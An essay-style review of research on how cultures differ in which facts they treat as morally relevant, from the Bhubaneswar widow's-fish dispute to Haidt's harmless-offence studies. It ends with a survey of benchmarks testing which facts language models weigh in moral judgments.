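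Participants also rated how relevant each concern was to them, which shows whether people know what affects their judgments. Across 71 societies, the stated relevance of inconsiderateness correlated at 0.84 with how strongly it affected judgments of behaviour. The correlation was 0.37 for vulgarity and 0.25 for lack of sense. People's ratings were therefore a good guide to how societies differ on inconsiderateness, but a poor guide to how they differ on vulgarity and lack of sense.

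How much of the variation comes from the situation also depends on which situations the researchers choose. Their list included gatherings as different as a funeral and a party. If it had contained only a park, a pavement and a bus, the situation would probably have made less difference, and society would have accounted for a larger share. The published analysis also leaves out questions about who was acting or watching, such as whether the person was a man or a woman. Societies might disagree much more about whether a woman may laugh loudly in the street than about whether anyone may laugh at a funeral. People can also think behaviour is inappropriate without thinking it immoral, as with reading a newspaper at the cinema.

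### People who do not take online surveys

The participants in these studies were more alike in age and education than their countries' populations are. In the Global Study, at least 55 per cent of participants were students, and the average age was 27. In the study by Bago and colleagues, the average age was 26 and most participants were educated. About a third of those in the 42-country trolley study were young, college-educated men. Students in Lagos and Rome may share more experiences with each other than with elderly farmers in their own countries, so these samples could exaggerate how far societies agree.

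The Global Study provides some reassurance. Average answers about abortion, divorce and homosexuality in its societies correlated at 0.72 with those from representative surveys, and its students and non-students had similar values. But these results can't show what people outside such surveys would say about behaviour at a funeral. An online survey would probably miss people like the Himba and the Yasawans, whose judgments of intent were unusual.

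Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, tested the trolley problem in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. They added a version in which a man can save five people from a cattle stampede either by closing a gate, which sends the cattle towards one person, or by pushing someone off a fence into their path. In this version, 94 per cent of respondents said they would close the gate and 62 per cent said they would push. The gap was smaller in the trolley version (94 against 78 per cent) and not statistically significant. In a second study, 120 villagers rated the man's decision, and their ratings did not differ significantly between pushing and the alternative in either version. Villagers may give less weight than people elsewhere to whether someone is pushed to his death as a means of saving others, although the samples were too small to rule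 out a modest effect.

The villagers also made no distinction between causing a death and letting it happen. They judged a man who called someone into the path of a truck to save five others about as favourably as one who failed to warn him. An earlier study of a rural Maya community in Mexico found the same. According to The Psychologist, the researchers on that study thought the community's close relationships, and the obligations they bring, probably explained the result. If people owe each other protection, failing to warn someone can be as serious as causing their death.

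Among the Yali of Papua, few people would sacrifice one man to save five. Winking and Koster cite the researchers' explanation that participants feared the dead man's relatives would take revenge. The story didn't mention relatives, but a killing among the Yali could lead to more deaths, so participants may have rejected the sacrifice because they expected more than one person to die.

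## How much of the difference comes from beliefs about the facts?

The Yali who feared revenge and the Malagasy who expect incest to ruin the crops may agree with people elsewhere about which facts matter and differ only in what they believe about the world. The same could be true of any two groups that judge a case differently. Dixon and Moore (1990), in *The Development of Perspective Taking*, distinguish between the information another person has and the weight that person gives it, both of which a child must allow for when predicting that person's moral judgment. Psychologists who compare cultures have to make the same distinction.

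### The widow who eats fish

The best-known dispute about this concerns a story about a widow who eats fish. It was one of 39 stories used in *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller, 1987), which compared Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in eastern India, with Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood in Chicago. The researchers interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen, from Brahmin and "Untouchable" families in India and from Jewish and Christian families in Chicago.

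The study challenged Elliot Turiel's theory that people everywhere distinguish moral rules, which concern welfare, justice or rights, from conventions. Children think it is fine to leave the classroom without permission if a teacher says there is no rule against it, but they still think hitting is wrong even if she says there is no rule against hitting. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) questions the evidence that people in all cultures respond this way.

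Haidt (1992), in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*, summarises the dispute. Every Indian group treated rules about food, clothing and the roles of the sexes as moral obligations that hold everywhere, while Americans thought some of them were conventions. Shweder and his co-authors concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention and saw the social order as a moral order, even where its rules prevented no harm. On this reading, the fact that a woman is a widow is morally relevant to what she may eat in Bhubaneswar but not in Chicago.

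Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in 1987 that the two groups were judging different acts. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her desires and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans would presumably agree that it is wrong to insult one's husband, but they don't believe that eating fish leads to such an insult. The three researchers also noted that the Americans in the study had called surprisingly few acts conventional, so the interview questions may have discouraged that answer in both places.

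One further fact would separate the two readings. Researchers could ask people in Bhubaneswar to suppose that fish has no effect on desire and that the dead know nothing about what the living eat. If people then dropped their objection, Turiel would be right about this case. If they still objected, the rule would matter to them apart from the harm. The result could also fall in between, as in these invented ratings on a scale from −2 (mildest) to +2 (harshest):

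| | Widow eats fish | Married woman eats fish | Weight of widowhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyde Park | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Bhubaneswar, with people's own beliefs | 1.8 | −1.2 | 3.0 |
| Bhubaneswar, supposing fish does no harm | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The difference in weight between the two places falls from 3.0 to 0.6 once everyone reasons from the same beliefs. Beliefs about fish and spirits would then account for four-fifths of the disagreement. The rest would be a disagreement about relevance, or would come from some other belief that the researchers did not mention.

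Even without the objection, Turiel's side would have more to explain. A dead husband can be offended by his widow's desires only if he still has some claim on her. An American who believed in ghosts might say that a marriage ends at death, so the ghost has no right to complain. The harm in Turiel's explanation therefore depends partly on a moral view about what widows owe their dead husbands. Researchers could investigate that view by asking whether a widower who acts on his desires wrongs his dead wife. If people said no, they would be treating the surviving spouse's sex as morally relevant, unless they also believed that dead wives don't mind.

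### Supposing a different fact

Cecilia Wainryb, who has worked with Turiel, used this approach in a series of experiments that began in 1991. Participants first judged an act based on their own beliefs, then changed their judgment when told to suppose that a different factual belief was true. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb cites this work as evidence that children and adults judge an act by their understanding of the relevant facts.

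Two fathers might disagree about smacking. One thinks it teaches children to behave, and the other thinks it only frightens them. If someone asks the first father to suppose that smacking teaches nothing, and he then says it is wrong, the two never disagreed about whether a child's welfare matters. If he still defends it, perhaps because he thinks a naughty child deserves pain, his judgment did not rest on the belief that smacking teaches children to behave.

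People sometimes cite beliefs that don't affect their decisions. Haidt describes experiments in which Paul Rozin and Carol Nemeroff dipped a cockroach in a glass of juice and asked people why they wouldn't drink it. Most said that cockroaches carry germs, but nobody changed their mind when they learned that this cockroach was sterilised. An anthropologist who only recorded the stated reason would have attributed the refusal to a belief about germs.

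Wainryb's method can detect this because it measures whether the judgment changes. But supposing something during an interview is not the same as believing it, and a participant may change her answer because the interviewer seems to expect it. A devout person may also be unable to imagine that the dead are unaware of the living. And these experiments show only that a belief can support a moral judgment. Any estimate of how often such beliefs explain moral differences between cultures depends on which disagreements researchers choose to study.

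### The same word for two different acts

The psychologist Karl Duncker made a similar argument in 1939, which Ragsdale sets out in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*. In biblical times it was a sin to charge interest on a loan, and now it is routine. Duncker denied that this was a change in moral principle. People used to borrow mainly because they were in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, people borrow to make a profit, so it is fair for the lender to receive a share. Duncker concluded that there were "two different meanings of money-lending". He thought that anthropologists had not shown a basic moral difference, which would require two groups to judge an act in opposite ways even though it meant the same to both.

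In his example, unlike that of the widow's fish, the ancient critic of interest and the modern banker may both be right about the loans they know, because the loans themselves have changed. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, describes this as applying the same values in different conditions. An easy way to test this explanation is to ask the banker about someone who charges a starving family interest on a loan for bread. Wong also gives the relativist's reply that such explanations work for some disagreements but not for others, such as those about eating animals or killing one innocent person to save a hundred.

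Duncker's word "meaning" can also be too broad. Ragsdale applies it to abortion, where opponents generally believe that the foetus is fully human and supporters generally deny it. But two doctors could agree about everything a scan can reveal and still disagree about whether the foetus is fully human. If "fully human" means "has a right to life", their disagreement is moral, and calling it a difference in meaning obscures that.

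Ragsdale found something similar when he asked people to rank values and then explain what each one meant to them. People who ranked equality first described it very differently from people who ranked it last. He takes this as support for Duncker, but people may also describe a value unflatteringly because they already dislike it.

### Birds on strings

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that would remain even when people agreed about the facts. He did fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954. Doris and Stich describe one of his examples in *As a Matter of Fact*. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One informant told Brandt, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this."

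Many white Americans would have objected, so Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference. His informants did not think that animals could not feel pain, or that animals would be rewarded in an afterlife for their suffering. The Hopi seemed to regard animals as "closer to the human species than does the average white man". Brandt concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that ethnography seldom allows much confidence on such questions.

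This mattered to Brandt because he thought people should test their moral judgments against the attitudes they would have if they were impartial, in a normal state of mind, and fully informed about and vividly aware of the facts. If everyone's attitudes would then agree, the same judgments would be justified for everyone, but if the Hopi and white Americans would still disagree about the birds, each judgment could be justified for the people who made it.

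The example is good but not conclusive, because Brandt could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. The birds' owners were also children, and adults who didn't object may have been making allowances for their age or may have thought it wrong to interfere in children's games. Brandt could have tested this by asking about a grown man who treated a bird the same way. The example also doesn't establish whether the Hopi gave a bird's pain no weight or only a little. To find out, Brandt could have asked whether playing with the bird would be worse if it suffered more.

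For Brandt, one moral disagreement that persists after people agree on the facts is enough to refute the idea that all moral disagreements are factual. But the example of birds on strings can't establish descriptive moral relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines as the much stronger claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and more significant than any agreements.

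### Wrong though nobody is hurt

Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias designed their 1993 study to avoid the problem with the widow's fish. They wrote stories about offensive but harmless acts and asked participants whether anyone was hurt. If people who saw no victim still condemned an act, a hidden belief about harm could not easily explain the condemnation.

They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the richer south of Brazil, and in Recife in the poorer north-east. The sample in each city was 60 adults aged 19 to 26 and 60 children aged 10 to 12, half of them from richer backgrounds and half from poorer ones. The table shows how often participants thought somebody might be harmed.

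| Story | Harm to whoever did it | Harm to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| A woman cuts up her old flag and cleans her bathroom with it | 9% | 14% |
| A son breaks his promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week | 19% | 19% |
| A family eats its dog after a car has killed it | 24% | 13% |
| A brother and sister secretly kiss on the mouth | 34% | 19% |
| A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it (adults only) | 37% | 8% |

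The researchers also asked about two foreign countries, one where people often did such things and one where they never did. University students in all three cities, and richer children in Philadelphia, mostly thought both customs were all right. In the other eight groups, people generally thought one of the customs was bad. The average gap between the two sets of groups was 51 percentage points. The pattern hardly changed when Haidt kept only the answers of people who said that nobody was harmed and that seeing the act would bother them.

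Turiel's side can reply that many participants perceived harm anyway. They named a victim in 38 per cent of cases, and some of these answers reflected real differences in belief. Someone who believes that the dead watch over the living may well think that the son's broken promise hurts his mother.

Haidt suspects that people often condemned the act first and looked for a victim afterwards. One participant said the flag might harm the woman by clogging her sink. The interviewer asked about harm only after participants had said how wrong the act was and why, so they already had a judgment to defend. Whether the act would bother them predicted their moral judgments better than whether they thought it harmed anyone. Perceived harm seemed to be the better predictor only among Philadelphia's students, and that difference was not statistically significant.

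In the other 62 per cent of cases, participants said that nobody was harmed, which is harder for Turiel to explain. But some of the stories test his theory better than others. A son who breaks his word to his mother may wrong her without hurting her, and Turiel's definition of morality includes rights and justice as well as welfare. The dog and the chicken are better tests because it is hard to say whose rights the family or the man has violated.

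Some of the 51-point gap also reflects a general reluctance to criticise other countries. In the four more tolerant groups, large minorities would not say it was wrong everywhere for a girl to push a boy off a swing and hurt him. Haidt allowed for this by subtracting each group's answers about the harmless stories from its answers about the swing. The resulting difference was still larger in Philadelphia than in Recife, and larger among richer participants than poorer ones, but it was not significant in four of the Brazilian groups.

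That comes close to measuring how much weight people give to harm when they decide whether an act is wrong everywhere, although pushing a boy off a swing differs from eating a dog in more than whether there is a victim. Still, the study is good evidence that beliefs about who gets hurt do not explain the whole difference.

### Disagreement within a culture

Among the adults in Haidt's study, social class made much more difference than city. Students in Philadelphia answered far more like Brazilian students than like their poorer neighbours. Class may not be the only reason. In Philadelphia, all the richer participants were white and all the poorer ones Black. In Porto Alegre, the poorer adults were maids, gardeners and other manual workers in the homes of the interviewers' classmates, and may have been careful about what they said. But a comparison of students alone would have suggested that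 Brazilians and Americans largely agreed about these stories.

Wainryb argues that a culture does not have a single moral outlook, and that people with less power often judge their society's practices differently from people with more. She and Turiel studied the Druze of northern Israel, whose families are strongly patriarchal. Participants of both sexes thought a wife or daughter should give in when her husband or father objected to what she was doing, but should not interfere when she objected to what he was doing.

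Most of the women and girls said that the men's demands were unfair, but they also expected that a woman who refused would face divorce, violence or being thrown out of the house. So when a Druze girl says that a daughter should obey, she may be giving advice about how to stay safe, based on a factual belief about what fathers do, rather than agreeing that a man's wishes count for more. An interviewer who never asked whether the demand was fair would record her as agreeing with her father.

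Researchers have had the same dispute about Bhubaneswar. In 1998, Usha Menon and Shweder reported that Hindu women there complained loudly, stalled and withheld advice when they felt unappreciated. Menon and Shweder thought the women were expressing displeasure with their families, but still saw them as upholding the moral order. Wainryb objects that this interpretation downplays genuine resistance. Complaints alone can't settle the dispute, because a woman may resent a duty she accepts or perform one she thinks is unjust. To find out which facts matter to widows, researchers would have to ask them in private whether the rules about food are fair.

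Two societies that are each divided in this way can still differ on average, and Wainryb accepts that there are important differences between them. But the objection does count against statements such as "in Bhubaneswar, widowhood is relevant to what a woman may eat", unless they specify how many people think so and which people they are.

### When information can settle a disagreement

Turiel is right that researchers can't infer a disagreement about relevance until they know what people believe about the case. Wainryb's experiments show that changing a belief can change a judgment, and the beliefs about fish could explain much of the disagreement about the widow. Shweder is also right that some people's morality extends beyond harm, because many of Haidt's participants condemned acts that they considered harmless. The evidence does not support the claim that factual beliefs explain all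 the differences, or that each culture has its own agreed list of relevant facts. Nobody can yet say what share of the differences between cultures comes from beliefs, because most studies of relevance did not ask participants to judge the same case under different beliefs.

How much of a disagreement comes from beliefs about the facts affects how people might resolve it. The two fathers could look at research on whether smacking improves behaviour, and one of them might change his mind. No research can establish whether a dead man is offended by his widow's supper, so that disagreement may last even though it is partly about a fact. Brandt found no fact left to dispute in the case of the birds, so an objector could only argue that pain matters whoever feels it, or try to make the bird's suffering more vivid.

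The same behaviour can come from a belief about the facts or from a moral view. A son who hides his mother's cancer diagnosis because he fears it would destroy her will to live might change his mind if he saw evidence from India that patients who know their diagnosis are no more depressed than those who don't. If he hides it because he thinks the decision belongs to the family, that evidence doesn't address his reason.

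## Which facts do language models treat as relevant?

Suppose a language model gives the same verdict as most people on 95 of 100 stories like the one about the man who knocked over the market stall. It may be weighing intent, as Ruth does, or the trader's loss, as Paul does. Or it may have learned only that people usually condemn whoever does the "smashing" in a story. If most of the stories describe someone who causes a real loss on purpose, all three methods will produce about the same score.

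Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) draw an analogy with arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as believing that division always makes numbers smaller. They also cite experiments in which researchers reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording a story without changing its moral content.

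Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the two tasks formally. The first is to predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgments j that a population π would give to a moral question q. The second is to use a moral theory T to produce a judgment and a justification that follows from T's principles and the relevant features of q. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. It might correctly predict that 80 per cent of people will condemn the man at the stall but be unable to work out what would excuse him, or it might apply a theory without error and reach a verdict that most people reject.

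### Finding the facts in a story

Most test stories help the model identify the morally relevant facts. Kilov's team points out that these stories leave out irrelevant details, use verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and end with a question that presents the story as a dilemma. For example, "A man spitefully smashes a poor trader's pots" leaves a reader little to work out, because it states both the man's motive and the trader's poverty.

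Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with six models. In the first, the models and a group of lay people read twelve stories from earlier research. They listed the morally relevant features of each story, divided 100 points among those features by importance, explained why each mattered, reached an overall judgment, and named any further information that might be relevant. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

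The second experiment used twelve unpublished stories with morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts mixed in among irrelevant ones. This time professional philosophers answered too, and 586 people compared the answers. The table shows how often the judges would prefer a model's list of relevant features to a lay person's, calculated from the published estimates. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

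| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the lay people at anything. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude were better at weighting the features, GPT-4o at giving reasons, Llama at reaching a clear judgment, and all except o1 and Claude at noticing missing information. On the new stories, Claude and Gemini were worse at both finding and weighting the features. None of the six models differed from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a judgment, and only Gemini was better at noticing missing information. So the weakness was in working out what mattered, and models that struggled with this could still reason acceptably about the features they had listed.

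The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers used each model's first answer but the best of four to six lay people's answers to each published story. The philosophers' answers were also the best of three, yet they did no better than the lay people's. The irrelevant details may not explain the whole decline, because the two experiments differed in other ways. For example, the models may have been trained on the published stories, and the new stories lacked loaded words.

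Who the judges were matters most for a comparison of cultures. In the first experiment, 69 per cent of them lived in the United States or Canada, and in the second, 73 per cent lived in the United Kingdom. A list of relevant features counted as "better" if these judges preferred it. If a model had listed the shame a theft brings on the thief's clan, they might have marked the list down for including something irrelevant.

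### Marking answers against a list

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee et al., 2025) tests the same ability on a much larger scale. For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid. Each criterion is weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). In one dilemma, a climber on a Himalayan expedition shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the leader must choose between turning back and continuing valuable medical research. The reasoning earns points for recognising that several moral issues are involved and loses points for claiming that one option is universally correct.

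About 39 per cent of the criteria come under "identifying". The instructions to the experts define this as finding the key considerations and the conflicts between them without highlighting irrelevant factors. The reasoning should also avoid unwarranted assumptions, including those about "cultural or societal context", state any assumption the argument needs, and mention any important defeaters.

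That is a good description of what a careful adviser would do in an unfamiliar society. But the benchmark reports a single score for all of it, so readers can't tell whether a model missed an excuse, assumed everyone lived in America, or forgot one of the people affected. The 14 models met 52.7 per cent of the identifying criteria on average. Qwen3-235B did best (69.1 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst (32.1 per cent), with GPT-5 (55.9 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.1 (52.8 per cent) in between.

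These scores are for the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Companies often release only a summary of that reasoning, so a score may be low because the summary was short. Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same company, and Chiu's team suspects this is because the smaller models write out more of their steps. Kierans and colleagues object that this kind of scoring can reward a model for listing a consideration that its argument doesn't use, and penalise a model for using one without stating it.

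The criteria are also culturally limited. About 83 per cent of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A second expert reviewed each list and was told to remove any criterion that assumed a claim many moral philosophers reject. This review protects the benchmark from one person's prejudices, but it also tends to remove criteria based on facts whose relevance societies disagree about, such as a dead husband's wishes.

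### Adding facts that should not matter

Another approach is to add irrelevant facts to a case, keep the relevant ones the same, and see whether the models' answers change. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models listed the relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then of the same cases with an emotional anecdote, extra details or an unrelated earlier conversation added.

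The researchers measured how similar the models' lists of features were, using software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. A model's lists for the same case, with and without the additions, averaged 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for its lists for unrelated cases. The additions usually changed how many features a model listed but not, by this measure, what the list was about. A tiny older model's lists for the same case were much less similar, sometimes no more so than lists for unrelated cases, which shows that the measure can detect a failure.

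This result is more encouraging than the 2025 one, but it is narrower, because nobody checked whether the features were the right ones. As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model that produced the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable. It is also easy to beat the score for unrelated cases. A list for the market stall could leave out "he tripped", the one fact that decides the case for Ruth, and still resemble the original far more than it resembles a list about a hospital.

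Verdicts seem less stable. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and three small models moral dilemmas with short added anecdotes about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They left out anything as serious as a death in the family, because that could excuse someone from their usual duties and so would be relevant. In dilemmas with no clear answer, the anecdotes changed the probability that a model would choose a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average.

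An unpleasant anecdote also changed the judgments of two small models in some clear cases. Llama 3.2 3B became 30 points less likely to choose the right action in cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and Gemma 3 4B became 48 points more likely to call other people's everyday behaviour wrong.

The two studies do not contradict each other. In most of the tests by Shaw and colleagues, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and three of the four models were very small. The eight newer models had time to reason, but they listed features without giving a verdict. A model could list the same features both times and still give different verdicts. Testing for that would require both a list and a verdict from the same model on the same case.

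### Changing a fact that might matter

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, come closest to the vignette experiments on people. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing the leader of a gang to save its hostages. They then changed one element of the story and calculated

shift = P(break the rule | changed story) − P(break the rule | original story)

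This is the weight of the change, measured the same way for a model as for a society. One version of the story stated the benefit of breaking the rule ("to prevent greater loss of life"). Another described the victims' suffering vividly, and in a third the victims were family or others close to the decision-maker. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule in all three versions, mostly by 5 to 15 points.

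Only the third version clearly changes a fact. Readers of the original already know that killing the leader will save the hostages, and can guess that the hostages are terrified. No version made an irrelevant change for comparison. Such a change might also have moved the answers, because irrelevant anecdotes moved them by similar amounts on the dilemmas Shaw took from the same collection. But Shaw's figures count movement in either direction. Here nearly every model moved the same way, which irrelevant text would not obviously cause. So at least part of the effect probably comes from the content of the changes.

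Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to the victims being close to them (12 points), then to vivid suffering (11) and least to an explicit benefit (8). On average, the models showed the reverse order. The next table compares four of the models with these people. The first column of figures shows how often each model agreed with people about the original story. The other columns show how closely the model's shifts followed people's shifts from one dilemma to the next, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

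| Model | Agreement on original story | Explicit benefit | Vivid suffering | Close relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small older model, agreed with people's verdicts least often but followed their response to suffering most closely. This is direct evidence that a model can match people's verdicts without responding to the same facts, and vice versa. The evidence about any particular model is not strong, because with 20 dilemmas a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and most of these correlations do not.

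Researchers can also adjust how much weight a model gives to a fact. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the internal activity of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the original and the changed stories and subtracted one from the other. Adding the difference back while the model was working made it respond more strongly to the change, and subtracting it made the response disappear or reverse. These adjustments also lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by one to three points. Developers may therefore be able to set roughly how much a family tie counts, though somebody would have to decide how much it should count. All the dilemmas were in English, and the study did not compare the people surveyed by culture.

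### Does the language change the facts?

When a model judges a story differently in Chinese and in English, the cause could be the language of the story or the language of the reasoning. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two by testing nine models in all four combinations on 847 dilemmas from a US-based online forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, until she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

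Changing the language of the reasoning shifted how often a model condemned someone by about 7 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the story shifted it by about 3.5. The models were generally more lenient when everything was in Chinese. Language may not be the only cause, because the prompt to reason in Chinese included an instruction to think as a native speaker, and the resulting reasoning was only about a quarter as long.

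Li's team then examined which moral concerns predicted a harsh verdict. Five models, including some of those being tested, had rated how prominent care, equality, loyalty and several further concerns were in each dilemma, so the ratings and the verdicts may share the same biases. The researchers fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds of condemning = b0 + b1·Care + b2·Equality + b3·Loyalty + …

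The constant b0 changed with the language of the reasoning, but the ranking of the other coefficients stayed nearly the same (average rank correlation 0.88). Li and colleagues conclude that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. If they are right, the language mainly affects the models' verdicts rather than which facts they treat as relevant.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two languages can rank the concerns in the same order and still give them different weights, as happened with Ernie, a Chinese model. An average can also hide reversals in single cases. In the paternity test dilemma, for example, the emphasis moved from equality in English to loyalty in Chinese. The concerns are also broad themes that vary between dilemmas along with everything else. Li's team changed the language but never a fact, so nobody knows whether proof of the girlfriend's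 honesty would have counted for as much in Chinese as in English. Facts are easier to vary in trolley problems, and MultiTP, an earlier project that Li's team cites, found systematic differences between languages in how models answer them.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' verdicts and stated reasons in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of its four sets of dilemmas included answers from native speakers of each language. The 13 models matched those answers best in English (0.75 out of 1) and worst in Arabic (0.47) and Hindi (0.32). A bad translation can't explain the gap, because the models' answers in each language were compared with those of its own speakers.

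The reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts did. The best-performing model appealed to overall consequences more often than to any other kind of reason in every language except Hindi, where it appealed most often to duty. Farid and colleagues infer that changing the language changes a model's judgments without giving it the moral outlook of that language's speakers. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on another model's classification of the arguments, and a stated reason is not always what produced the verdict, as Haidt suspected of his own participants. This study did not vary any facts either.

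### What models know about other societies

A model that knew which facts a society considers relevant might use them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge against the 90-society Global Study of Everyday Norms. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating for all 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

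All four models made societies look too similar, with the spread of their estimates across societies only 43 to 49 per cent of the real spread. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given combination, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Asking in the local language helped a little, but none detected the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey had used the same Arabic text.

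Within each society, by contrast, the models' ratings of the 150 combinations were more spread out than the participants' ratings. The models' ratings therefore depended too much on what someone does and where, and too little on which society is judging. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings second closest to its estimates for the United States. A user who doesn't mention a country may therefore get answers that roughly match the model's estimates of American norms.

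The study compares ratings but does not isolate the weight of any one fact, although its design would allow this. Every behaviour appears in all ten situations, so an analyst could calculate the difference between the ratings for laughing at a funeral and laughing at a party in each society, then check whether the models' ratings show the same difference.

### Who chooses the facts to test?

Kierans and colleagues argue that nobody has a general method for identifying the morally relevant features of a situation. Researchers have asked models to pick out the important information from several versions of one story. This works in controlled settings but does not generalize to new kinds of cases. There is also no unified computational account of how people identify these features, so every test is limited to the features its designers thought of. Sauter and Schirmer could measure the weight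 of a family tie because they had decided to vary it, and an answer earns credit on MoReBench only for considerations that an expert wrote down.

As a remedy, they propose working with experts to state formally what each major moral theory requires, since a theory usually specifies which features count. In utilitarianism, for example, everyone's welfare counts, while in Kant's theory it matters whether someone is being used merely as a means. This would make tests easier to compare and would show whether a model had misunderstood a principle or only misapplied it.

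A list of morally relevant features compiled from the five theories Kierans's team names would help less with disagreements between cultures. Those theories are consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism, all standard in English-speaking philosophy departments. Kohlberg's scheme for scoring moral reasons had no category for the unity of all life, and the list could have similar gaps. It might well omit the date of a father's death, which made a son's haircut wrong according to Brahmins in Bhubaneswar. Researchers learned that the date mattered by interviewing people there.

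## What should an AI ask before it answers a moral question?

A language model can ask the user questions before it answers. Suppose a user writes that her brother had his hair cut on Tuesday and their mother is furious, and asks who is in the right. She doesn't mention that their father died the week before. The model won't find this out by asking whether the brother is old enough to decide for himself, but it probably will if it asks whether anything has happened in the family lately.

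An assistant that asks a question assumes that the answer could matter. If it asks only whether everyone consented, it has already assumed that consent is what counts, and the user may adopt that assumption without noticing. When a son asks whether to hide his mother's cancer diagnosis from her, an assistant that asks what she would want treats the decision as hers, while one that asks what the family has decided treats it as theirs. An assistant that asks nothing also takes a position, because it must either guess the missing facts or treat them as irrelevant.

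### Questions that could change the verdict

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to choose systematically which questions to ask before making a moral judgment. It builds on Delphi, a model that rates short descriptions of acts as bad, OK or good, and trains a second model to generate questions whose possible answers would make Delphi's ratings differ as much as possible. If someone offers a cup of coffee, for example, it is more useful to ask who they offered it to than when, because the recipient could be a colleague or a toddler, while the time would rarely change the rating.

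During training, the system writes a question and then invents two answers, one that should strengthen the original judgment and one that should weaken it. Delphi judges the act again with each answer added, which gives two sets of probabilities for bad, OK and good. The reward for the question is the distance between them:

reward = JSD(P with weakening answer, P with strengthening answer)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and, measured in bits, 1 when they don't overlap at all.

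The reward depends on who judges. Suppose Ruth or Paul replaced Delphi as the judge, and the question was whether the man at the market stall knocked it over on purpose. If he did, each has a 90 per cent chance of calling the act bad and a 10 per cent chance of calling it OK. If he tripped, the chance of "bad" falls to 10 per cent for Ruth but stays at 90 per cent for Paul. The reward for asking is 0.53 with Ruth as judge and zero with Paul, so a system trained on Paul's judgments would learn never to ask about intent. Most of the people whose judgments and questions went into ClarifyDelphi lived in the United States, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that it represents Western perspectives.

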